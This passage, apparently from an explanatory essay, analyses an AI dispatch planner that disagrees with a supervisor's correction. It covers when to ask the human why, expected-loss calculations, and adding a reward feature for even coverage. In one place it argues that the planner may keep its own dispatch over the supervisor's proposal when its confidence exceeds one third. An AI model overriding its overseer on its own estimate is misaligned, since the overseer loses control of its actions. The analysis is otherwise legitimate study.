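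| The supervisor's reason | It is a real cost that the reward function leaves out | It rests on a factual mistake |

Checking the contracts would reveal the clerk's error in a minute, without any inference about the supervisor. Repair records take longer to become informative. If the supervisor says that repairperson 2 never fails, one recorded failure proves them wrong, but the planner's success rate of 0.9 is harder to disprove. At that rate, 20 repairs in a row would all succeed 12% of the time, and it would take 44 successes in a row to bring the probability down to 1%.

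Past dispatches could support the kind of test ASQ uses, but late repairs also vary because faults occur by chance. The planner would have to simulate supervisors who care about location 1 and supervisors who ignore it, then check which group the real record resembles. Even then, ASQ needs to ask the person before it can distinguish neglect from indifference.

Sometimes the planner has to act before it can find out whether its weight is right. In the invented example, (1, 1) is better by 20 if the planner's weight of 1 for location 1 is right. Suppose the only alternative is a weight of 0.5, which would make (2, 1) better by 10. If q is the probability that the planner's weight is right, choosing (1, 1) has an expected loss of 10(1 − q), and choosing (2, 1) has an expected loss of 20q. The planner should therefore keep its own dispatch, (1, 1), if q is above one third.

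At q = 0.5, that choice still has an expected loss of 5, about one of repairperson 1's wages. Checking the contract first is worthwhile if it costs less than that, and a recurring disagreement would justify a more expensive check. A q of 0.5 justifies sending both people to location 1, but it gives the planner no grounds for saying that the supervisor's weight is wrong.

In the published demonstration, the hypothetical user proposed (2, 1) to spread the repairpeople more evenly. None of the five reward features measures evenness, so the method could express the preference only as a lower weight on location 1. Asking the user why would have revealed this. If the firm also values even coverage, it could add a sixth feature, such as a penalty for each faulty location that nobody visits. All three locations had faults at that point, so (1, 1) leaves two unvisited and (2, 1) leaves one. If (1,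 1) led by 20, as in the invented example, a penalty above 20 would reverse the choice without lowering the weight on location 1.
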